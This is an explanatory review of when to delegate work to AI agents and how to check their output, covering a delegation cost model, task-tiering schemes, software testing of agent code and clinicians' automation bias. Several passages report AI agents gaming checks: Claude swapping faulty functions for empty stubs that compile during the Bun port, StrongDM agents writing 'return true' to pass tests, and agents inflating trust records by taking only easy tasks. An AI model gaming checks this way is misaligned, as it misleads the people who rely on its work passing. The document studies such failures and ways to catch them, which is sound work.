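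In their main illustration the AI gets 65% of tasks right and the worker gets 75% right. Suppose she delegates 100 tasks and catches half of the AI's errors. The AI gets 65 right and 35 wrong. She catches 17 or 18 of the wrong ones, redoes them, and gets three-quarters of those right, which adds about 13. The total is 78%, better than either of them alone:

65% + (35% × 50% × 75%) = 78%

If she checked nothing, the figure would be 65%. Catching every error would raise it by about 26 percentage points, to 91%. She needs ten of those points to do as well as she does by hand, so she breaks even when she catches 10/26 of the errors, or about 38%. The people working alone in the Stanford study caught slightly less than that, 36.7%, though their tasks were different.

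The model probably makes delegation look better than it is, for two reasons. In the model, the worker never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one, so she never redoes correct work. The model also compares checked AI work with unchecked human work. If a colleague caught half of the worker's own errors and she redid those tasks, she would get 84% right without any AI. Delegation might still be worthwhile because it is cheaper, but the 78% doesn't show that it is more accurate than human work reviewed equally well.

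The conflict arises because the worker and her employer have different stakes. In the illustration, the worker gains 8 points when a task succeeds and loses 6 when it fails, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. Her effort is also measured in points, which are subtracted in full from her payoff and at 30% from the employer's. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 2 points of effort, and that she is so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth her time.

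| | Worker's average score | Employer's average score |
|---|---|---|
| She does the task by hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| She delegates and doesn't check | 3.1 | 4.9 |

She gains 0.6 points by delegating, and her employer loses 2. She delegates even though she knows exactly how often the AI errs, because most of the damage falls on others.

Workers who differ only slightly in how much effort a task takes them can behave very differently. A worker who delegates without checking loses 1.4 points on average through the extra errors. If doing a task by hand takes her 1.3 points of effort, she does all of her tasks by hand, but if it takes 1.5, she delegates all of them and her success rate drops from 75% to 65%. She never delegates only some of them because every task in the model is alike, so the same choice is best for all of them.

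As a result, improving either the worker's checking or the AI can lower her success rate. Suppose a task takes 1 point of effort, and the worker isn't quite good enough at checking to make delegation worthwhile. She does everything by hand and gets 75% right. If training makes her slightly better at checking, she may start to delegate and catch only about 35% of the AI's errors, just below the break-even point. Her success rate then falls to about 74%. A better AI can cause a larger drop. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who is bad at checking and used to work by hand will now delegate without checking, and her success rate will fall from 75% to 70%.

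Huang and colleagues chose their numbers to make these effects visible, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how common the effects are in real workplaces. The sudden switch also depends on the assumption that the hundredth task is as easy to delegate as the first. When they make each additional task harder to delegate than the last, the worker delegates some of her tasks and the change becomes gradual, though she may still delegate too much.

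Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, while the AI alone did so in 14. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and would have needed to catch about 28% to break even. But the loss was only two cases out of 38, which could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues say the exercise is not a validation.

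In the model, an employer that can see how much effort workers put into checking can get more of them to check by paying for that effort. Paying more for successful results can also improve the work, but the extra pay may exceed what the employer gains.

### Three published schemes

Employers rarely have all the numbers the formula needs. Several researchers have proposed ways to sort tasks by features that are easier to judge.

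*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) sorts tasks into four zones, based on whether an agent can do the task for less than a human's wage and whether a human can verify the result within a "verification budget". That budget is the most anyone would pay for the assurance.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
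| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They define the cost of verification as the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, whereas a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was a mistake. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome, but they expect fewer people to gain that experience as agents take over junior work. Multiplying the wage by the whole delay probably overstates the cost in some cases, since nobody has to pay a radiologist to wait for interval cancers to appear. They count the whole delay because someone remains liable for the undetected error during that time.

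They expect firms to use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray describes companies whose AI systems write more code than anyone can review, and adds, "Often, the code ships anyway." Catalini suggests that companies able to underwrite the risk of AI errors will profit. Underwriting would protect a customer who can't check the work, but to set a price, the underwriter would have to find the error rate of work the customer can't check.

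*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a more practical scheme for teams that work with AI. The team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easy the output is to verify, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on this type of task. A matrix uses these ratings to assign the task to one of four tiers. In Tier 1, a human does the work with some AI help. In Tier 2, the AI does the work and a human reviews all of it before delivery. In Tier 3, humans check a sample afterwards, and in Tier 4, the AI works independently within limits, with periodic audits. The team doesn't use AI for tasks marked "AI-restricted".

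| Task and the AI's record on it | Minor consequences | Medium consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to verify, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, verifiable with effort, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Partly defined, verifiable with effort, established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
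| Partly defined, verifiable with effort, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| No record | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

Bara makes it slower to move a task up a tier than down. Moving from Tier 3 to Tier 4 takes at least eight work cycles with an acceptable error rate and no critical errors. A single critical error moves a task down immediately, and any team member can trigger that move. This asymmetry is sensible because teams under pressure tend to delegate too much.

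HAIF counts cycles, which is a weakness because the statistical evidence depends on the number of cases checked. Bara recommends that a new team in Tier 3 start by checking 20% of its output. A team that produces ten items per cycle would check 16 in eight cycles, and even if all 16 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 17%. A team that produces 1,000 items per cycle would check 1,600 in eight cycles, and finding no errors would put the rate below 0.2%. Bara does refer teams with enough data to standard statistical methods for choosing their samples.

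Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task attributes for a delegator to consider: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background and sensitive information the task needs) and subjectivity. This is the most complete list of the three, but it has no weights or thresholds, so two careful managers could use it and reach opposite decisions. They also point out that delegation has overheads, such as agreeing on terms and verifying the result, and that short, low-stakes tasks with a fairly certain outcome may not justify an elaborate procedure.

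The list is in some tension with their "contract-first" rule, which requires a precise check. When they describe verifiability as an attribute, they allow tasks that are hard to verify, such as open-ended research, if the worker is highly trusted or the oversight is intensive. Trust would depend on a record of past work, which an agent can inflate by accepting only easy tasks. A good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a hard one, and so is an audit of simple cases.

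### Where the schemes disagree

The formula favours giving the agent the task where it errs 2% of the time, a mistake costs $50,000 and nobody can afford to check each case. Bara's matrix classifies the task as AI-restricted, Catalini and colleagues would put it in the Runaway Risk Zone, and the contract-first rule would have the company split the task further or keep it. Neither the matrix nor the four zones include the human's error rate, so they don't account for the fact that the employee makes more mistakes than the agent.

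Whether the company should follow the schemes depends on where the 2% figure comes from. If it is a guess, or comes from the seller's tests on other tasks, their caution is justified. If the company has paid for a proper audit, the schemes are too strict, because they treat a task as unverifiable when nobody can check every case, even if experts can check a sample well.

They also treat high stakes differently. In HAIF, more serious consequences never increase the AI's autonomy. For Catalini and colleagues, a more valuable task can justify a larger verification budget, which may move it into the safe zone. Both approaches can be reasonable. A hospital might refuse to let an agent set drug doses unsupervised but let it propose them once a pharmacist has time to check each one.

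Nobody has tested any of the three schemes in the field. The zones come from an economic model, and Tomašev and colleagues offer a conceptual proposal. Bara demonstrates HAIF on an invented six-person software team and describes its thresholds as reasoned estimates. The mathematics of sampling is much better established, but it applies only where whoever checks the sample can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

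### Mistakes that someone can undo

Reversibility deserves more weight than its place in the list of eleven attributes suggests. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system automatically reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but would have it stop or call a human if the task is critical and irreversible. Bara also wants delegation to be reversible, but means that a team can easily give the task back to a human. That helps with the next case but can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

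In the formula, reversibility reduces the damage per mistake. In the earlier example, the employee errs 3% of the time, the agent errs 4% of the time, and no check is planned. If the company discovers half of all mistakes within a week, and undoing one of these costs $1,000 instead of the full $50,000, the average damage falls to $25,500. The agent's extra mistakes then cost $255 per case, which is less than the $300 it saves, so the company should now delegate.

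Making an action reversible may therefore be easier than building a better check. A company could delay an agent's payments by a day, or have the agent archive files instead of deleting them. But this works only if someone notices the mistake in time. An employer can easily reverse its rejection of a job applicant, for instance, but it seldom learns that the rejection was a mistake.

### One mistake in many copies

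A group of people and many copies of one agent can perform the same on average and still differ seriously. Suppose the company handles 1,000 cases a month. Its employees err in 3% of them, mostly independently, so they make about 30 mistakes a month and hardly ever more than 50. The expected loss is $1.5 million a month, and a bad month costs perhaps $2.5 million.

Now suppose an agent normally makes no mistakes, but each month there is a 2% chance that an update or a new kind of input introduces a flaw that spoils every case. Its average error rate is 2%, and its expected loss is only $1 million a month, so the agent is the better choice by the formula. But when the flaw appears, the company loses $50 million in a single month, and the lower average doesn't help if the company can't survive that loss. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that failures in a network of agents are more likely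 to happen together when the network relies on too few different systems.

This kind of error also makes the audit unreliable. If the specialist draws all 300 cases from one month, she will find no mistakes 98% of the time, and the company will wrongly conclude that the error rate is below 1%. Because the cases share a single source of error, they provide about as much evidence as one observation. To show with 95% confidence that the monthly chance of such a flaw is below 2%, the company would need 149 clean months. That is more than twelve years, and the company would have replaced the agent by then.

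With a check, though, the repetition is an advantage. A reviewer might read 20 random cases on the first day of each month, before the results go out. She would almost immediately discover a flaw that spoils every case, unless she relies on a copy of the same agent, and one correction would fix all the copies. If the same number of mistakes were scattered at random, her 20 cases would include one only about a third of the time.

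## Software tests as a check on agents

Tests work best as a check on an agent when a working version of the program already exists, because the new version can be compared with the old one. The best example so far is probably Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

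### The Bun port

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and for each piece of code at least two copies that hadn't written it looked for bugs. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, reported about 16,000 errors in the first full draft, and the agents fixed them overnight.

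Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they work equally well on the Zig version and the Rust version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Within two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests. Sumner made the port the official version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

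Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, where something that used to work stopped working. One came from code inside a debugging statement. Zig always runs such code, but Rust leaves it out of the builds meant for users, so a feature that worked for developers broke for some users. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig version.

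The team has fixed all 19, and that is a very good record for half a million lines. Sumner has an interest in the result, since Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude. But Anthropic has relied on the port in Claude Code, its coding agent, since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of the port in his own copy.

Few projects could easily repeat this rewrite. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says it takes a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Sumner's agents used about $165,000 of computing at list prices.

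People who rebuild the source code of old video games have an even stricter reference. They start from the finished game's machine instructions and write source code that should produce them. A computer compiles the new source and compares the result with the original byte by byte. This is ideal work for an agent because every attempt can be checked exactly, without human judgment. But compilers discard most names and comments, so source code can match the game perfectly and still be almost impossible to read.

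### What each kind of test catches

Most software work has no finished version to copy, so somebody has to write down what the program should do. Suppose an agent writes an app that splits a restaurant bill equally and rounds each share to the nearest cent. The compiler will reject code that tries to divide the bill by a customer's name. A unit test, which checks one small part of a program on a chosen example, might confirm that $30 split among three people is $10 each. An end-to-end test opens the app, enters a bill as a customer would and checks what appears on the screen, so it can catch a button that does nothing.

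None of these would necessarily catch the error when a $10 bill is split three ways at $3.33 each, which leaves the restaurant a cent short. A property-based test would find it quickly. The programmer states a rule, in this case that the shares must add up to the bill, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of bills to find one that breaks it. If an older version of the app exists, a computer can also run the same random bills through both versions and compare the results, but this won't reveal the error if the old version also loses the cent.

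| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Code that breaks the language's rules, including many memory errors in Rust | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Unit test | A wrong result on an example somebody chose | Other inputs, and faults in how the parts fit together |
| End-to-end test | A user's task that fails somewhere along the way | Rare tasks, and misuse that nobody tries |
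| Property-based test | Inputs that break a stated rule, even ones nobody would have thought of | Rules nobody stated, and inputs the tool rarely generates |
| Comparison with an old version | Differences in behaviour on the inputs tried | Mistakes that both versions share, and anything new |

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, would choose end-to-end tests if limited to one kind, because an agent may build its own misunderstanding into a unit test, while an end-to-end test checks an outcome, such as whether a customer's order goes through. He accepts that end-to-end tests are slower and fail at random more often, so he recommends only a few, for the most important tasks. He also likes property-based tests for agents because they make the agent handle inputs it didn't pick.

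An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude started replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile. Sumner changed the instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

### When agents write the tests

Agents make it easy to get many tests, but less easy to get good ones. Osmani is more optimistic, arguing that good tests are now easy to get because people can ask an agent for them. In September 2026 the programmer Dan Luu published an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program for Zstd, a format for compressing data. He tried 26 versions of the instructions. One gave no advice on testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as property-based testing or Lean. He ran each version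 80 times at each of two effort levels and graded the programs on tests the agents couldn't see.

No version of the advice did much better than giving no advice, which scored well above average. The agents usually wrote the tests they would have written anyway, or used the technique on parts of the program that were unlikely to contain bugs. For example, Zstd reads some data in the opposite order from how it was written, and the agents often forgot this. Their tests didn't catch the mistake because the test data was the same forwards and backwards.

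Asking the agents to compare two implementations didn't help either, because they tended to write the same code twice, with the same bug in both copies. When Luu asked for fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs, they mostly sent random bytes that the program immediately rejected as invalid. Agents generated random but well-formed inputs in only 10 of 160 runs, and half of those runs exposed real bugs.

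Luu warns against taking the exact ranking of techniques seriously, since many of the differences could be due to chance. The details of what the agents did are more useful. Agents told to write tests before the code produced twice as many tests as usual, but their programs were worse than average. The number of tests is a poor guide to how many mistakes they catch, so a manager who sees a thousand passing tests should ask who decided what they test.

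### Software that no human reads

Sumner read much of the new code himself, but StrongDM's three-person AI team does not allow humans to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), who leads the team, gives these rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. StrongDM's products control who can get into other companies' systems.

The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing "return true", which passes any test that checks only for the answer "true" but does nothing else. So the team began writing scenarios, which describe how a user would carry out a whole task, and kept them hidden from the coding agents so that the agents couldn't tailor their code to them. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

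StrongDM's software also has to work with outside services, so the team had agents build working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google products. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the agents worked from the services' public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with the libraries other programmers use to connect to those services. This is a sensible choice because the people who wrote the libraries didn't share the agents' assumptions.

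Willison visited the team in October 2025, and the imitation services impressed him most. He also finds the hidden scenarios fascinating and compares them to hiring an outside team of testers. But he asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests, and thinks this may be the most important question in software development. He also balked at McCarthy's suggestion to spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, which Willison calculates as $20,000 a month.

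Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the judge is the same kind of technology as the builder and may have the same blind spots. Hiding the scenarios does not remove any shared blind spots. Users of security software also seem to me too easy to satisfy.

A satisfaction score is a poor fit for software that controls access, because the person who does the damage may be satisfied too. If the program lets 1,000 simulated employees into the systems they need and also lets a dismissed employee into payroll, all 1,001 get what they asked for. StrongDM can write scenarios where the program should refuse access, but only for break-ins that someone has thought of.

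Neither McCarthy nor Willison gives a count of faults or break-ins, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the method does better or worse than ordinary review. Delinea, another security company, has since bought StrongDM, but the purchase may have had nothing to do with the method. Others in the industry doubt that the approach is ready. According to AAIF, the company HumanLayer argues that software can't have a "dark factory", one that runs without people, until agents have much better verifiers.

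### Would a maintainer accept it?

In many projects, a change must do more than pass the tests to be accepted. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to accept. In research published in March 2026, four maintainers from three widely used Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and grades the solution by running tests. All but 31 had passed.

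Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers scored models relative to that baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automated tests did. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to check. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem, faults that better tests could have caught.

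The "half" figure may not hold for today's agents. It comes from models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in the second half of 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Most of the improvement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, so newer models probably have fewer patches rejected for poor code quality.

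The comparison was also hard on the AI because each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. The researchers expect that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The comparison was lenient in that the maintainers disregarded the patches' lack of proper tests. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools, and the study covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments seemed to grow over time, but this trend largely disappears when the comparison includes only the best model of each period.

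### Patches that pass and are still unsafe

Security holes are harder for a maintainer to spot than clumsy code, and a program can do everything its users want and still have one. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems. They confirmed that 170 of the 1,030 usable results passed the available tests but still had a security weakness.

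In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user input, which let attackers run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

In almost half of the 170 failures, as in this one, the agent left out a protection the task called for. In 31% it introduced a new weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. In the remaining 21% it added a defence that an attacker could get around. These failures had the highest average risk score, and they may also be the most likely to fool a reviewer, who sees a defence and looks no further.

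All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and Bai and colleagues chose the tasks to find many types of failure, so the 170 can't be used to estimate how often current agents leave such holes. The shared model may also explain why different systems so often left the same weakness in the same task. But the tests would have missed these holes whichever model wrote the code, because a test that sends only harmless inputs can't distinguish a safe program from an unsafe one.

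Other checks can catch security weaknesses that software tests miss. Bai and colleagues used a standard security scanner and a scoring formula to flag suspect patches, then examined each one by hand. Anyone who delegates this kind of work could run the same scanner before accepting a patch. The scanner would miss some weaknesses, and so would the study, since Bai and colleagues examined only the flagged patches.

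### Eight weeks of passing tests

Tests usually run before software goes into use, and some faults appear only afterwards. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant built from AI models, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information and send its owner messages. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Over eight weeks it still had 22 incidents in which something went wrong but every automated indicator showed normal operation. These incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

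In one incident, a badly encoded character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in the data that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was no crisis, but the system sent the analysis to the owner as routine news. In another case, 12 tests passed because they used a heading format that the real system never produced.

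Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that none of the checks in place at the time could have fully prevented any of them, although two might have given a partial warning. In 12 incidents, the checks missed a type of problem nobody had thought of. The checks he added afterwards would prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring, at least in large part. A person reading the system's messages discovered about 70% of the failures.

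The tests caught none of the incidents because Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed. We therefore can't calculate from the study what share of failures the 4,286 tests caught, and it may have been very high. The study also covers only one system with one operator, who judged his own work with help from Claude. It does show how failures get past a large test suite, and that a person who reads the output can notice problems that thousands of tests miss.

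Wu found that 67 of his checks always passed because they had been running empty code for months. One of his remedies, which deserves wider use, is to break the system on purpose whenever he adds a check and see whether the check fails. Anyone who relies on an agent's tests could similarly plant 50 bugs and count how many the tests catch. That would give a rough catch rate, though only for the kinds of bug somebody thought to plant.

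### What engineers keep for themselves

In Anthropic's 2025 survey, its engineers kept high-level design and matters of taste for themselves. LeadDev's *When you should delegate to AI (and when you shouldn’t)* (2026) is stricter than most of those engineers were. It recommends delegating only work that is verifiable, low risk and boring, and only when it is easy to define what counts as finished. StrongDM's team reserves much less for humans, who, according to StrongDM's *Factory*, specify what the software should do and correct the system that builds it.

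Experienced engineers are giving up reading every line of code, which used to be the obvious task to reserve for humans. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admits that he no longer reviews all the code his agents write, even for software that other people use. He compares this to relying on another team in a large company, whose code he wouldn't read unless something went wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because, unlike a team, an agent has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each success makes him more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment. He now puts more weight on whether somebody has used a program for a couple of weeks than on its tests and documentation, which an agent can produce in half an hour.

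Osmani thinks people should spend less time reading code and more time building checks that the agent can run itself. A human is still responsible for the result, but reviews evidence that the code works as well as the changes. When the agent makes a mistake, the human adds a test or a rule to prevent a repeat. Anthropic does much the same on a larger scale. Boris Cherny, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks production code written by Claude should meet a stricter standard than code written by people, and lists tests, daily fuzzing and automated security reviews among the company's safeguards.

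Osmani is right that this is a better use of most engineers' time. A person who reads a million lines will miss a lot, and Sumner couldn't have ported Bun that way. But Luu's experiment suggests that people can't yet leave the design of the checks to the agent. Someone has to know that Zstd reverses the order of some data, and choose test data that would reveal a mistake in handling that order.

In practice, many teams stop reading the code without building the checks. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams used more AI, code changes merged without any review rose by 31%, and incidents per change more than tripled. Osmani points out that Faros sells products in this market. The figures also can't show how much of the rise in incidents came from skipping reviews, because many other things changed at the same time.

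He would base the amount of review on how much damage a fault could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A programmer whose weekend project has a dozen users can rely almost entirely on tests, but a team that handles customers' money needs more review.

### What tests leave unchecked

Tests cover only part of security, because an attacker looks for the input that nobody tested. More checking helps a lot. After an outsider reported problems in Datasette, Willison's program for publishing data, he and a colleague had three AI models audit it, and the models helped them find some very subtle bugs. For most of the problems, one of the two men had a test written to demonstrate the fault and the other had the fault fixed, so two people looked at each problem. Sumner's team now fuzzes Bun around the clock, and 100 billion runs have led to about 15 proposed fixes.

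Tests also don't show whether people will be able to maintain the code. AAIF reports that an engineer can now finish in two hours what used to take two days, without understanding the code well enough to repair it if it breaks overnight. The engineer Austin Brown calls this "comprehension debt". It may matter less if agents become good enough to make the repairs themselves, but a company that relies on agents for repairs has no fallback when the agent fails.

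Faults that depend on the real environment are hard to test for in advance, but can sometimes be found easily after release. A company can release a change to a few users first and have someone read what the program produces. This works well for harmless, visible faults, such as a wrongly coloured help page, but badly for a fault that exposes private records without any visible sign.

The hardest mistake to catch is a wrong idea of what the program should do. Suppose the friends with the bill-splitting app wanted each person to pay for what they ate. The agent could fix the missing cent, pass every test and match the old version exactly, and the person who only had soup would still pay for a share of the steak. An agent can help by asking what the friends want before it starts, but only they can say whether the answer is right.

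## Doctors as a check on AI advice

Clinical decision support software advises clinicians, for example by warning that two drugs interact or by marking a suspicious area on a scan. A doctor then accepts or overrides the advice, and hospitals tend to treat her decision as the main safeguard against software errors.

A doctor works separately from the software and can reject its advice, so she could be a real check. But she adds no safety if she accepts whatever appears on the screen. Her value as a check depends on the share of errors she catches, which several experiments have estimated by giving clinicians wrong advice.

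### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A doctor makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice, for example by withholding a safe drug because of a false alarm. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

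In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested for both errors in 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Every patient's list included one clearly dangerous prescription, and one of these nine could have been lethal. For three patients, the software warned only about the dangerous prescription. For another three, it missed the danger and warned about a safe medicine. For the remaining three, it gave no warnings, and the students knew they had to look for errors themselves.

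The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, including from each alert. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check each one against the reference.

| | Missed the dangerous prescription | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 49% | 7% |
| Software right | 8% | 5% |
| Software wrong | 78% | 64% |

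On their own, the students caught about half of the dangerous prescriptions. When the software missed the danger, they caught only 22%.

The lack of a warning may not explain all of that drop. Whenever the software missed a danger, it also raised a false alarm, and a student who had just dealt with the alarm may have assumed it was the only problem on the list. Most of the students also rated their knowledge of medicines as fair or worse, so qualified doctors might do better.

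Even so, the software was well worth having for catching dangerous prescriptions. If it missed one danger in ten, the figures in the table imply that students using it would miss about 15% of dangerous prescriptions, compared with 49% without it. It would have to miss nearly 60% of them before students did worse with it than without it. A much lower rate of false alarms would be enough to do harm. If they appeared on more than about 4% of lists, students would leave out safe medicines more often than they do unaided. These estimates assume that students would react the same way to software that was wrong less often, but they might well trust it more and check it less.

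So automation bias isn't in itself a reason to do without the software. But a hospital can't assume that a doctor who finds half of all errors when working alone will also find half of the errors the software misses.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experience helps doctors catch wrong AI advice, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

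When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels did about equally well. When it was wrong, the share of mammograms they graded correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the inexperienced, from 81% to 25% among the moderately experienced, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The last group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but it contained only five people.

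These figures probably overstate the harm. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI. Some of the 80% accuracy must have come from seeing the right answer on the screen, and nobody knows how many of the 12 misleading cases the radiologists would have got wrong anyway.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same ones with a commercial AI system six weeks later. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when using AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

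False flags had no such effect. Of the healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. The readers may simply have become less inclined to suspect cancer the second time, which would have made them both miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The AI's failure to flag cancers may therefore account for only part of the fall in detection. But Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong, which a general change of attitude wouldn't explain.

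The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than any screening programme would accept. In ordinary screening the same weakness would affect few women, and in the large Swedish trial, AI-supported reading didn't lead to more interval cancers. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a study published a week after Taib's found that AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Both results can be true, because AI can help readers find more cancers overall while making them worse at finding the ones it misses.

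### Training doctors to question AI

Teaching doctors about AI's mistakes seems an obvious way to keep them from trusting it too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with serious errors planted in three of the six cases.

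Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the planted errors lowered scores by 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if scores didn't fall on the three cases with sound recommendations, they fell by an average of about 28 points on the other three. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

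Twenty hours of training didn't make these physicians a reliable check, but it may still have helped. Every participant had received the training, as Sánchez (2026) points out in the research review *Augmentation or erosion?*, so we don't know how untrained physicians would have done, and they might have lost 25 points.

### Bad advice from colleagues

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from a colleague misleads doctors too. On this view, the experiments reveal a weakness in how people take advice, and there is no special reason to distrust machines. They argue that how closely doctors scrutinize advice should depend on its source's measured performance.

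Their claim about colleagues has good support. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

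Inaccurate advice harmed doctors' performance as much when it was labeled as coming from a human as when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. A doctor's stated distrust of AI advice is therefore a poor sign that they are checking it carefully.

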